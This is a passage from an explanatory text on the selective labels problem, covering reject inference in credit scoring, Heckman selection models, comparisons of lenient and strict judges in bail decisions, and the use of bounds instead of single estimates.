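Parceling requires the lender to guess how much the officer knew. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, offered a way to estimate it, which he applied to a model of women's labour supply. The method uses one equation for the decision and one for the outcome. It is easiest to follow with an outcome that is an amount, such as the share of a loan that the lender would lose:

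Approval: A* = Wγ + η, and the lender approves if A* > 0

Loss: L* = Xβ + ε, recorded only if the lender approves

W holds the recorded features that affect approval, with weights γ, and X holds those that affect the loss, with weights β. η is everything else that swayed the decision, such as the officer's impression at the interview, and ε is everything else that affects the loss. Heckman assumed that η and ε are jointly normal with correlation ρ. If good impressions tend to go with smaller losses, ρ is negative. If ρ is zero, the officer's impressions were unrelated to repayment and outcomes are missing at random.

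Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, gives the average outcome among approved cases. In the notation used here it is

E(L* | approved, X, W) = Xβ + ρσλ(Wγ)

where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The second term is the correction. The function λ(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z), called the inverse Mills ratio, divides the height of the normal curve at z by the area to the left of z. It equals the average impression made by the people who got through, in standard deviations above the mean. An applicant whose recorded features gave a 90 percent chance of approval hardly needed to impress anyone, and λ is 0.20. For an applicant with a 25 percent chance λ is 1.27, because the officer approved such people only when something about them stood out. Their recorded losses are therefore a poor guide to how others with the same features would have done.

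The analyst first fits the approval equation to all applicants, including rejected ones, and computes λ for each borrower. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of the borrowers' losses on X and λ. If the assumptions hold, the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the coefficients on X are free of selection bias.

Repayment is usually a yes-or-no outcome. For this, Kozodoi and colleagues point to a version by Meng and Schmidt (1985) called the bivariate probit model, which studies of reject inference commonly use. A person defaults if a hidden score Xβ + ε is above zero, and both ε and η have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that an applicant gets a loan and defaults on it is

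P(D = 1, Y* = 1 | X, W) = Φ₂(Wγ, Xβ; ρ)

where Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution function with correlation ρ. The analyst chooses γ, β and ρ to make the recorded decisions and outcomes as probable as possible. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) lists applications of Heckman's approach to business and consumer loans going back to 2001. Greene (1998), whose credit card data *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables* (2016) reanalyses, had also urged lenders to model the selection and include applicants they turned down.

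### The variable that Heckman's model needs

The data on the 1,000 applicants don't determine ρ in the bivariate probit. The lender observes four rates, the approval rate and the default rate among borrowers for each kind of credit record. The model has five unknowns: an approval level and a default level for each kind of record, plus ρ. It can therefore match all four rates exactly at any value of ρ, but the overall default rate it gives depends on which value the lender picks. That rate is 13 percent when ρ is 0, 17 percent at −0.2, 22 percent at −0.4 and 28 percent at −0.6.

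The remedy is a variable that affects approval but not repayment, which econometricians call an exclusion restriction. Suppose the lender has a monthly budget and its officer becomes stricter in the last week, but that week's applicants are no different from the rest. The lender then has eight rates, four from each part of the month, and only seven unknowns, because the timing changes the approval levels but not the default levels or ρ. If borrowers default less often when the officer is stricter, the officer must be rejecting the riskier of the applicants who look alike on paper.

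Without such a variable, a lender with many features can still estimate ρ, but only because the model assumes linear hidden scores and normal errors. Ding fitted models with heavier-tailed errors to three data sets from earlier studies and found that whether selection appeared to matter depended heavily on the assumed distribution. Feelders (2003), in *An Overview of Model Based Reject Inference for Credit Scoring*, advises lenders to avoid the bivariate probit, or at least check how much its results change with the assumptions. Feelders also lists three studies in which the estimated correlation had an unexpected sign, implying that lenders had approved the riskier of otherwise similar applicants. Lenders may have done so, but a poorly determined ρ would produce the same result.

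Suitable variables are hard to find in credit. Lenders design scorecards to predict default, so they have little reason to include anything unrelated to repayment. A related method uses a shadow variable, which predicts repayment but doesn't otherwise affect approval. *The price of a weak shadow variable* shows that scorecards designed to predict default tend to rule out these variables too.

Even with a good excluded variable, the model corrects for only one kind of unrecorded information. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) examine when the correction helps. Suppose a lender automatically refuses everyone with a court judgment for debt and then leaves judgments out of its new default model. Outcomes are missing not at random, but the approval rule has no unexplained part that could correlate with ε, so the bivariate probit does no better than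 an ordinary model. The bivariate probit can help when officers override the scorecard because of information that bears on repayment but isn't in the default model. If that information is in the default model, there is no bias left to correct.

### Hand and Henley's argument

In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), Hand and Henley sorted reject inference methods into those that extrapolate from approved applicants, those that use the distribution of features among rejected applicants, and those that bring in supplementary information. They concluded that the distribution of rejected applicants' features can't help unless the lender makes additional assumptions.

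The reason is visible in the likelihood, which is the probability that a model gives to everything in the file. An approved applicant contributes the probability of being approved and then having the recorded outcome. A rejected applicant has no recorded outcome, so the contribution adds up both possibilities:

P(D = 0, Y* = 1 | X) + P(D = 0, Y* = 0 | X) = P(D = 0 | X)

The total is the rejection rate among people with those features. A lender can know this rate exactly without knowing how it divides between people who would have defaulted and people who would have repaid. In the example, the officer rejected 75 percent of applicants with weak records, made up of 35 percent who would have defaulted and 40 percent who would have repaid. The file would look the same if all 75 percent would have defaulted, or if all would have repaid. Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*,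 makes the same point in terms of the likelihood's parameters, and adds that much earlier work rested on a poor understanding of what rejected applicants' files could offer.

Banasik and Crook restate the argument as a dilemma in which a good model gains nothing from reject inference either way. If a single model holds for both approved and rejected applicants, the lender can estimate it from the approved ones without bias, though with less precision. If no single model holds for both, the lender's model is wrong, and the lender should look for a better one instead of patching it.

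Practitioners reply, as Banasik and Crook also report, that a lender can't easily tell whether its model holds for everybody, so it uses reject inference as a failsafe. In their view, the correction is useless at worst, and at best it removes part of the bias. Reweighting can have that benefit, because it can help a model of the wrong shape fit the kinds of applicant that are scarce among borrowers. But reject inference can also make a model worse. In the example, a score cutoff of 50 percent did worse than leaving the rejected applicants out, because it reversed the ranking of strong and weak records.

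Hand and Henley's conclusion is conditional, though. Rejected applicants' features can become informative under a further assumption, and the rest of the case for inference depends on this. Feelders gives an example in which equal numbers of applicants would repay and default. The repayers' scores form a bell curve centred on 6 and the defaulters' scores one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the lender approves everyone above 3. Among borrowers, defaulters have an average score of 3.53 and make up only 14 percent, so anyone who fits two bell curves to the borrowers alone will get the defaulters' curve badly wrong. Including the rejected applicants' scores fills in the missing part of that curve, and an analyst can then recover both. All the extra information comes from assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve. When Ehrhardt and colleagues simulated data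 of this kind, a model that made the correct assumption beat logistic regression once the cutoff was strict.

### Known disease rates and informed doctors

Bell curves are a mathematical convenience, and few lenders would have grounds for believing in them. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use assumptions that come from knowledge of the subject. Their setting is medical testing. Each patient has a risk score r made up of recorded features and an unrecorded part Z, such as how ill the patient looks:

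r = Xβ + Z

The chance of disease rises with r, and the chance of being tested rises with αr + Xδ. Here α measures how closely testing follows risk, and δ captures everything else that makes doctors test some patients more than others, such as age-based screening rules or unequal access to care. Heckman's model is a special case in which Z is normally distributed and the outcome equals r. For yes-or-no outcomes, data alone may not be enough to recover the general model's parameters, as with the bivariate probit.

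Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. The prevalence constraint is that the share of the whole population with the disease is known from public health statistics. The expertise constraint is that doctors mostly test according to risk, so at least one feature affects testing only through r and its entry in δ is zero. A patient's height, for example, may slightly change the risk of cancer, but a doctor has no separate reason to test tall people.

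They prove that fixing one parameter at a value drawn from what the data already suggest can't, on average, make the estimates of the other parameters less precise. The proof covers only precision and assumes that the model is right. In simulations with 200 artificial data sets whose true values were known, both constraints also generally brought the estimates closer to the truth, except that the expertise constraint did not improve the estimate of how much the unrecorded part varies.

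Their main application is breast cancer among 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British health study. About 51 percent had a mammogram within ten years, and 3 percent of those had a cancer diagnosis. The rate among untested women can't be calculated from the mammogram records alone, but it can be with the overall rate, which the researchers set at 2 percent using national statistics. Tested women account for about 1.5 percentage points of the 2, so the rate among untested women must be about 1 percent, a third of the rate among the tested.

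With the constraint, the model's estimated risk rose with age throughout. Without it, estimated risk first rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical knowledge. Britain invites women for routine screening from the age of 50, so a younger woman who has a mammogram often has a particular reason for it, and the youngest tested women were an unusually high-risk group.

Some untested women came back for a later visit, which allowed a partial check. Among them, 4.1 percent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk had developed cancer, compared with 1.6 percent of the lowest fifth. The researchers had also held back data on family history of breast cancer, and these data agreed with the model's estimates of the unrecorded part. Of the women in the top fifth of those estimates, 15.6 percent had a family history of the disease, compared with 7.5 percent in the bottom fifth. Neither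 check is conclusive, since women who return for a follow-up may differ from those who don't, but a model that had badly misjudged the untested women would probably have failed them.

Knowing the overall default rate would help the lender just as much. If the lender somehow knew that 22 percent of all applicants would default, the bivariate probit would have five rates from which to estimate its five unknowns. It would give a ρ of about −0.4 and default rates of 10 percent for applicants with strong records and 40 percent for those with weak ones. Both rates match the true ones to the nearest percentage point, partly because the invented officer's impressions were about equally informative for both kinds of applicant, as the model assumes.

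The lender has trouble finding the 22 percent. Health agencies can estimate how common a cancer is among untested people, because most cancers are eventually discovered. A rejected applicant has no loan to default on, so there is no comparable statistic for everyone who applies to a given lender. Banasik and Crook describe a credit supplier that did have one, because it occasionally accepted almost everyone who applied and absorbed the losses.

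## The case for comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

A lender that accepts almost everyone, as the credit supplier described by Banasik and Crook occasionally did, can measure the overall default rate from its own records. No court releases every defendant, but some judges release a much larger share than others. If a court assigns cases by rota or by chance, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. A lenient judge will then release some people of a kind that a strict judge detains, and their behaviour is evidence about the outcomes that go unrecorded when the strict judge detains similar people.

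Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases, assigned at random. The lenient judge releases 90 people, and 18 of them miss a court date or are rearrested. The stricter judge releases 80, and 15 of them do. The two groups of 100 defendants differ only by chance, so the lenient judge's records include some of the outcomes missing from the stricter judge's.

The judge's identity plays the same role as the lender's monthly budget in the bivariate probit example, because it affects approval but not behaviour. Economists call such a variable an instrument, and a court creates one when it assigns judges by rota. The instrument also addresses the problem of unrecorded information. A judge may react to something a defendant says at the hearing, but the remark cannot affect which judge was assigned, because the rota was already fixed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*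 sets out the idea in these terms and describes earlier uses of it, including contraction, as heuristic.

### Contraction

To test a model at a chosen acceptance rate r by contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Find the judge with the highest acceptance rate. Call the number of cases this judge decided n and the number of people released m.
2. Rank the m released people by the model's risk score.
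3. Remove the riskiest m − rn of them, which leaves rn people.
4. Count the failures among those who are left and divide by n.

In the example, n is 100 and m is 90. The stricter judge released 80 percent, so the analyst removes the 10 people whom the model ranks as riskiest to bring the model to the same release rate. If 5 of them had failed, 13 failures remain, and the model's failure rate is 13 percent of all cases, compared with 15 percent for the stricter judge.

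Removing 10 of the lenient judge's 90 at random would take out 2 failures on average and leave a failure rate of 16 percent. The stricter judge did slightly better than that, and the model did better than the stricter judge.

The method doesn't require anyone to predict missing outcomes, and it allows judges to use information that the model lacks. *The Selective Labels Problem* reports experiments on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and presents them as evidence that the measure is useful for comparing people with models. Experiments in three such different fields are a fair test of whether the method is practical, but a weaker test of whether its estimates are right, because real records don't contain the outcomes of rejected people that one would want for checking them.

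Kleinberg and colleagues used the same reasoning when they simulated bail decisions in New York in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* also mentions that Bertsimas and Fazel-Zarandi (2022) extended this reasoning to the detention of immigrants, relying on quasi-random assignment to prisons with different release rates.

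### What contraction leaves untested

Contraction only removes people, so it can't test an acceptance rate higher than the most lenient judge's. In the example, it can't test a proposal to release 95 percent of defendants.

A less obvious limit is that contraction never lets the model release the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained. It therefore tests a joint policy in which the lenient judge decides first and the model then detains 10 more people. This joint policy is the same as the model's own policy if the model would also have detained the lenient judge's 10, but otherwise the two can differ quite a bit.

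Suppose the model ranks 4 of those 10 among the safest 80 defendants. Without the lenient judge's decisions, it would release those 4 and detain 14 of the other 90 people instead of 10. If 2 of the additional 4 detained had failed, 11 failures remain among the 76 released people with recorded outcomes, and the 4 without could add between 0 and 4 more. The model's failure rate is therefore between 11 and 15 percent, so it may be no better than the stricter judge. If the lenient judge detained those 4 for good reasons that aren't in the file, the rate is probably towards the top of that range. Contraction accounts for unrecorded information in the cases it counts, but it also credits the model with whatever the lenient judge noticed about the cases contraction leaves out.

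There may be some defendants whom every judge would detain, and comparing judges reveals nothing about them. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this agreement as information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes their method as filling in a bad outcome for cases that experts consistently reject. A model trained this way picks up the experts' shared knowledge and any mistake they all make.

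Samples can also be too small, because the method uses only one judge's cases. With 100 cases per judge, the standard error of the difference between 13 and 15 percent is about 5 points, more than twice the difference. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,400 cases from each judge. When caseloads are small, picking the judge with the highest acceptance rate also adds bias, because that judge may have drawn an unusually easy set of defendants.

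### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

Another method uses all the judges and tries to go beyond the most lenient of them. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly all defendants. With chance assignment, the misconduct rate among the people this judge released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the researchers estimate the rate from the trend across real judges. For each judge j they calculate

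π_j = the share of defendants whom the judge releases

ρ_j = the misconduct rate among the people released

They then fit a line or smooth curve to ρ as a function of π and read off its value at π = 1.

For the two judges in the example, the misconduct rate among released people is 18.75 percent when 80 percent are released and 20 percent when 90 percent are released. A straight line through these two points gives 21.25 percent when everyone is released. With the lenient judge's records alone, the rate could be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the 10 detained people would have committed misconduct, to 28 percent, if all of them would have.

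Extending the line therefore amounts to guessing that about a third of those 10 people would have failed. That is only slightly more than the difference between the two judges, which is 3 extra failures for 10 extra releases. The guess might be right, but even the lenient judge wouldn't release these people, and if half of them would have failed, the true rate is 23 percent. The curve may bend upwards at release rates above the lenient judge's, where there is no data. With many judges, some of them releasing nearly 100 percent of people, an analyst can see whether a bend has started and has less far to extrapolate.

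### When an exact answer is possible

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* asks what would have to be true for the judges' records to determine everyone's risk exactly, with no trend line. The answer is a formula:

P(Y* = 1 | X) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

Z denotes which judge heard the case, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. With two judges, the formula reduces to the difference in their failures divided by the difference in their releases. In the example, this is (18 − 15) / (90 − 80), or 30 percent.

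That answer can't be right, because the lenient judge's records rule out anything above 28 percent, leaving luck aside. The formula goes wrong because it treats the extra people whom the lenient judge releases as typical of all defendants. They usually aren't, because both judges release the people who look safe, so the choice of judge matters mainly for defendants who look riskier.

The paper proves that the formula holds if and only if one condition is met. Among people with the same recorded features, the amount by which the choice of judge affects a person's chance of release must be unrelated to that person's risk. It's hard to think of a court where this would be true, and the paper calls the requirements for an exact answer overly strong. If the condition did hold, the analyst could train a model simply by using the formula to estimate each person's risk, labeling the person by whether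 the estimate is above or below one half, and giving more weight to people whose estimates are further from one half. Since the condition usually won't hold, the paper also derives upper and lower limits, which are tighter than a single judge's records allow.

### The racial gap in New York City's release rates

The most developed use of extrapolation concerns race and bail. Arnold and colleagues have records of every arraignment, a defendant's first hearing after arrest, in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Judges released 72 percent of the defendants, and 30 percent of those released missed a court date or were rearrested. The release rate was 76 percent for white defendants and 69 percent for Black defendants.

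These rates don't measure how much of the gap is discrimination, because the groups may differ in how many people would commit misconduct. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three economists, estimated the gap between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The economists called this gap disparate impact, whatever its cause. Calculating it requires the misconduct rate that each group would have if judges released everyone, which they estimated by extrapolating across judges, separately for each race.

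The only missing number for each group is μ, the share of people in it who would commit misconduct. The release rate is πρ/μ among those people and π(1 − ρ)/(1 − μ) among everyone else in the group. In the table below, the first two rows are from New York, the third is invented to show how the calculation works, and the last two are calculated from the first three.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
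|---|---|---|
| Released | 76% | 69% |
| Misconduct among those released | 27% | 34% |
| Misconduct if all were released (μ, invented) | 35% | 44% |
| Released, among those who would commit misconduct | 59% | 53% |
| Released, among those who would not | 85% | 81% |

The gap shrinks from 7 points to about 5 when we compare only people who would commit misconduct, and to about 4 when we compare only people who would not. With these made-up values, about two-thirds of the original gap remains. The 2022 study also attributed about two-thirds of New York's gap to disparate impact, using its own estimates of μ.

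The answer is sensitive to μ, though. If the rate for Black defendants were 50 percent instead of 44, the average gap between people who would behave alike would fall to about 2 points. If both groups had the same rate, all 7 points would be disparate impact. The finding is therefore only as reliable as the extrapolation to a judge whom nobody has observed. The study adds a way to estimate μ from the behaviour of real defendants, whereas comparing raw release rates requires assuming that μ is the same for both groups.

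### Correcting a risk score

In the later paper, Arnold and colleagues studied algorithms instead of judges. They first built a conventional risk score by fitting a linear model to the released defendants. The model used 12 facts about each case, such as criminal history and the current charge, but not race. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential (Y*), the score was 2.5 percentage points, or 8 percent, higher for Black defendants than for white defendants.

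A score can produce such a gap without using race if its inputs differ by race among people who would behave alike. Write Γ_k for the racial difference in input k among people with the same Y*, and β_k for the weight that the model gives to that input. For a linear model,

gap in scores = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + ... + Γ_Kβ_K

If Black defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than white defendants with the same Y* to have a felony conviction, and the model added 5 points of risk for a conviction, that input would add half a point to the gap. In New York, nearly all the inputs raised the score for Black defendants. Past biased policing could produce such differences, since it would leave people who behave alike with different records.

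The researchers' remedy is to subtract Γ_k from input k for every Black defendant and then fit the model to the adjusted inputs. Both steps need information about detained people. However, a linear regression depends on the data only through averages, such as the average of Y* and the average of Y* multiplied by each input. The researchers could therefore extrapolate each average to a release rate of 100 percent without estimating what any particular detained person would have done.

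The corrected model had no racial gap of this kind, and its mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, was 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's. The researchers call this a rare "free lunch". In this case, comparing judges mattered mainly for accuracy. Correcting for missing outcomes alone cut the error by about 12.5 percent and hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap but raised the error slightly. When the researchers adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, without comparing judges, the remaining gap was small and statistically insignificant.

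The conventional model's mean squared error was 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from predicting a 50 percent risk for everyone. But the researchers had no outcomes for detained defendants, so they calculated both models' errors from the extrapolated averages. The model that corrects for missing outcomes is by definition the linear model with the lowest error on those averages, so it was bound to beat the conventional one. The size of the improvement in accuracy is informative if the extrapolation is accurate, but it isn't a separate check on the extrapolation.

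The researchers obtained similar results when they changed the form of the extrapolation, ran it separately for each courtroom, and counted only missed court dates or only rearrests. One arbitrary choice is therefore less likely to have produced the findings. But all these analyses rely on the same judges, none of whom released everyone.

A court using the corrected score would also face a legal problem, because the adjustment depends on each defendant's race. The researchers warn that explicit use of race could expose the court to a claim of disparate treatment. The conventional score could expose it to a claim of disparate impact. The researchers leave that conflict to policymakers. They also note that a score that is fair by their definition will generally be unfair by at least one other.

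### Chance assignment

All these methods require judges to receive similar cases. In New York, assignment is close to random only among people arrested at the same time and place. A judge in a court that hears mostly minor charges will release more people than an equally lenient colleague elsewhere. Arnold and colleagues therefore adjust for court and time, and find that the recorded characteristics of defendants and cases are then balanced across judges. This check can't cover unrecorded characteristics, but whoever draws up the rota normally doesn't know those either.

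Other institutions often have reasons to assign particular cases to particular people. A bank may send its difficult applications to its most experienced loan officers. These officers might then have a low approval rate and a high default rate, and an analyst who assumed random assignment would conclude that they were strict and bad at their jobs. Comparing the officers is of little use unless the bank recorded why it allocated each file, so that the analyst can compare them within each type of file.

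Release must also mean the same thing whichever judge grants it. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* builds this into its notation, which gives each person a single Y* that doesn't depend on the judge. But judges attach different conditions to release. If lenient judges order more supervision, the people they release may behave better because of it, and the trend across judges will then understate the risk of releasing everyone without supervision. Mungan (2026), in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, gives the example of a judge who encourages or helps defendants directly. Arnold and colleagues assume that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and cite earlier studies that support this for bail.

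### Judges who are strict about different people

The comparison assumes that the stricter judge in the example would detain everyone the lenient judge would, plus 10 more. Economists call this assumption monotonicity. We need it to conclude that the lenient judge released 10 people whom the stricter judge would have detained, and that 3 of them failed. Without it, the lenient judge might release 15 people whom the stricter judge would detain, and detain 5 whom the stricter judge would release. If none of those 5 would have failed, the totals would be the same as before, but the failure rate among the 15 would be 20 percent instead of 30.

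Monotonicity matters most in what economists call the judges design, in which researchers use random assignment to estimate the effect of a decision, such as the effect of detention on later crime. Average monotonicity, a weaker version, is enough for many of these studies. It requires that, for each defendant, the judges who would detain that person tend to have higher detention rates. Guido Imbens, who shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for work on such methods, said in his prize lecture that monotonicity is not so plausible when the instrument is a judge's leniency.

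Mungan shows that even the weaker version fails under fairly ordinary conditions. In the model, judges want to detain only people who would commit misconduct, but they have imperfect evidence about who would. Suppose this evidence is equally informative in both directions and judges wouldn't lean strongly towards either decision without it. Then, for each judge, the share of harmless people they detain equals the share of dangerous people they release, and judges differ only in how often they make mistakes.

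Suppose 40 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if released and the other 60 would not. A careful judge is wrong about 10 percent of each group, and a careless judge is wrong about 30 percent.

| | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detained who would commit misconduct | 36 | 28 |
| Detained who would not | 6 | 18 |
| Total detained | 42 | 46 |
| Released who commit misconduct | 4 | 12 |

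The careless judge has the higher detention rate and so looks stricter in the records. Yet the careless judge is less likely than the careful one to detain a defendant who would commit misconduct, which violates average monotonicity. Mungan adds that such violations can reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

A study by Chan and colleagues, cited by Mungan, offers evidence that this happens outside the model. Radiologists who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also more often missed it in sick ones. Researchers can rarely observe such a pattern directly among judges, because usually only one judge decides each case, but on panels several judges vote on the same case. One study of panels found that between about 4 and 11 percent of cases may violate average monotonicity. Its author argued that the resulting bias would be small, although this argument assumes that judges vote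 on a panel as they would decide alone.

Average monotonicity may be more likely to hold in bail decisions than in radiology. New York judges must by law release most defendants, so they start with a presumption of release that the evidence has to overcome. If the strength of this presumption varies widely between judges, that variation may outweigh differences in skill, and average monotonicity can then hold. Mungan cautions that even large differences in presumptions don't guarantee it.

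### Which methods depend on monotonicity

Contraction doesn't need monotonicity to estimate the failure rate of its joint policy, because it counts outcomes among one judge's cases. But the analyst can still credit the model with an advantage that comes from the judge. The careful judge in the table released 58 people, 4 of whom failed. If the analyst removes 4 of the 58 at random to match the careless judge's release rate, about 3.7 failures remain on average, compared with the careless judge's 12. A "model" that chooses at random then appears to beat the careless judge by 8 points, though the advantage is entirely the careful judge's. The analyst can catch this mistake by comparing the model with random removal, as in the first example.

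The exact formula doesn't assume monotonicity either. It instead assumes a condition about risk, which differences in skill can badly violate. For the careful and careless judges, the formula gives (4 − 12) / (58 − 54), a misconduct rate of minus 200 percent.

Arnold and colleagues say that their extrapolation doesn't require monotonicity, which is mathematically true. A judge who released everyone would make no selection, so that judge's skill wouldn't matter. Without such a judge, the method relies on the fitted curve being accurate near a release rate of 100 percent. A line through the careful and careless judges would also predict a negative misconduct rate. Two judges are an extreme case, and with many judges the differences in skill may average out along the curve, unless the more lenient judges are systematically more or less skilled.

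### How lenient the most lenient judges need to be

The risk from differences in skill shrinks as release rates rise. Suppose again that 40 percent of all defendants would commit misconduct. If a judge releases 95 percent of them, the misconduct rate among those released will be between 37 and 42 percent, however well or badly the judge chooses. If a judge releases 85 percent, the rate could be from 29 to 47 percent.

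Some of New York's judges release 85 percent or more of defendants. That is high enough for extrapolation to be reasonable, and it's one of the best cases available, but extending the curve to 100 percent still means going beyond the data. Because the unobserved group is a small share of all defendants, even a large error about their behaviour changes the overall rate by much less. An error of 20 points about the remaining 15 percent would move the overall rate by 3 points.

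Arnold and colleagues suggest that their methods could also be used in lending, medical diagnosis, hiring and foster care. Some of these uses would require much more extrapolation. The firm in the hiring study rejected about 95 percent of applicants at the résumé screen. A screener four times as generous as average would still pass only 20 percent, and a curve fitted to such screeners would provide very little information about the other 80 percent.

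Many lenders have no decision-makers to compare, since an automated scorecard applies one rule to everyone. Arnold and colleagues point out that other sources of variation could take the place of judges, such as policy or price changes that are as good as random. If a lender lowered its cutoff for a few months, for reasons unrelated to who was applying, it could compare the lenient period with a strict one much as a court compares judges. It would learn only about applicants whose scores fell between the two cutoffs.

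## The case for reporting a range instead of one number

The standard methods of reject inference produced estimates of the lender's overall default rate from 6.5 to 36.5 percent, because they made different assumptions about the 360 rejected applicants. A manager who sees only one of these numbers can't tell which assumption produced it. An estimate extrapolated across judges also hides an assumption about the curve beyond the most lenient judge.

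Rambachan and colleagues recommend reporting bounds instead of a single number. The analyst first calculates the bounds without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, then adds explicit assumptions so that readers can see how much each one narrows the range.

### The range with no assumptions

The overall default rate has a known part and an unknown part:

P(Y* = 1) = P(D = 1, Y* = 1) + P(D = 0) × P(Y* = 1 | D = 0)

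The first term is the share of all applicants who got a loan and defaulted, which is 65 in 1,000, or 6.5 percent. P(D = 0) is the rejection rate, 36 percent. The last term is the default rate that rejected applicants would have had. The lender doesn't know it, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The overall default rate is therefore between 6.5 percent, if all 360 rejected applicants would have repaid, and 42.5 percent, if they all would have defaulted. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind in work that began in 1989.

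The range is 36 points wide because the lender rejected 36 percent of its applicants. A lender with a million applications in the same proportions would have a range just as wide, whereas a confidence interval shrinks as the sample grows. An analyst needs both, since the endpoints, 6.5 and 42.5, are estimates from a sample.

The range is only 15 points wide for a judge who releases 85 percent of defendants. It would be at least 95 points wide, and almost useless, for the firm in the hiring study, which rejected nearly everyone.

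### Narrowing the range

Few people would believe either extreme about the lender's applicants. Suppose the lender assumes that rejected applicants would default at between one and three times the rate of approved applicants with the same credit record. Among approved applicants with strong records, 8.3 percent defaulted, so between 5 and 15 of the 60 rejected applicants with strong records would have defaulted. Among approved applicants with weak records, 20 percent defaulted, so between 60 and 180 of the 300 rejected applicants with weak records would have defaulted. Adding the 65 recorded defaults gives 130 to 260 defaults, or 13 to 26 percent of all applicants.

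| Assumed default rate of rejected applicants | Strong records | Weak records | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100% | 7.5–17.5% | 5–80% | 6.5–42.5% |
| 1 to 3 times the approved rate | 8.3–10% | 20–50% | 13–26% |
| 1 to 2 times the approved rate | 8.3–9.2% | 20–35% | 13–19.5% |
| Same as the approved rate | 8.3% | 20% | 13% |
| True rate | 10% | 40% | 22% |

As the third row shows, a lender that capped the multiplier at 2 would report a narrow range that excludes the true rate of 22 percent, and it couldn't detect the mistake from its files. The range is only as reliable as the assumption about the multiplier. That multiplier is the same quantity as the prudence factor in parceling, and the lender can't test it any better. But with bounds, the lender has to defend only a range of multipliers rather than a single value, and the reader can see that range.

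### Limits on the gap between rejected and approved people

Rambachan and colleagues build a general framework from this idea. For each set of recorded features x, they define the gap

δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

This is how much riskier rejected people are than approved people who look the same on paper. In the example it is about 17 points for strong records and 27 for weak ones. The true risk of everyone with features x is then

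P(Y* = 1 | X = x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x) + P(D = 0 | X = x) × δ(x)

For weak records, the risk is 20 + 0.75 × 26.7, or 40 percent. The analyst chooses lower and upper limits for δ(x), and the formula turns them into a range for the risk. If both limits are zero, the analyst is assuming that outcomes are missing at random. If the limits are as far apart as logically possible, the result is Manski's range.

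Many other methods for handling unrecorded information assume a limit on how strongly that information could have influenced the decision. Rambachan and colleagues think this limit is hard to judge when people made the decisions. In lending, the applicant also decides whether to accept the offer, so an analyst would have to reason about the hidden motives of both the lender and the applicant. Rambachan and colleagues avoid this by limiting outcomes, and they show how to translate the other kinds of limit into theirs.

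Limits can come from a multiplier or from a proxy, such as whether each applicant defaulted on a credit card. Suppose 40 percent of the 300 rejected applicants with weak records defaulted on a card, and the card record matches the loan outcome for 90 percent of approved applicants with weak records. If it matches equally often for the rejected applicants, it is wrong for 10 percent of them, so between 30 and 50 percent would have defaulted on the loan. The true figure is 47 percent. The method needs a card record for every applicant, and it fails if the card record matches the loan outcome less often for rejected applicants than for approved ones.

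Assigning defendants to judges by chance can also give limits, without a trend line or the assumption that a stricter judge would detain everyone a more lenient one would. The careful judge in the earlier example released 58 of 100 defendants, 4 of whom failed, so between 4 and 46 percent of all defendants would fail if released. The careless judge released 54, of whom 12 failed, so the range is 12 to 58 percent. Both judges saw the same mix of defendants, so the true rate must lie in both ranges, between 12 and 46 percent. The true rate is 40 percent, whereas the exact formula for comparing judges put it at minus 200 percent.

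### Ranges for a model's performance

Limits on risk also give limits on how well a model works. The earlier model rates the lender's applicants with weak records as risky and those with strong records as safe. If rejected applicants default at one to three times the approved rate, the share of defaulters whom the model rates as safe is between 20 percent (50 defaulters with strong records and 200 with weak ones) and 43 percent (60 with strong records and 80 with weak ones). The true value is 27 percent. The test on approved applicants gave 69 percent, which is outside the range.

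Calculating the range takes a few lines of arithmetic when there are two kinds of applicant. With hundreds of features, the lender must first estimate approval and default rates for every combination, and errors in those estimates can distort the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues correct for this by estimating the rates on one part of the data and the bounds on another, with an adjustment for the errors. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 500 features, the error in their upper limit on risk was 1.9 percent greater than with an ideal method given the true rates. Without the correction, it was 18.4 percent greater.

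### An Australian bank

They applied the framework to 372,346 personal loan applications made to Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to loans, of which 2 percent defaulted within five months. They assumed that applicants without loans would default at one to Γ times the rate of borrowers with the same features, and varied Γ.

The choice of Γ affected who would get credit. The researchers built one risk score from data on borrowers alone and another from the upper limit on risk with Γ set to 2. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching scores would reverse the decision for 10.1 percent of all applications.

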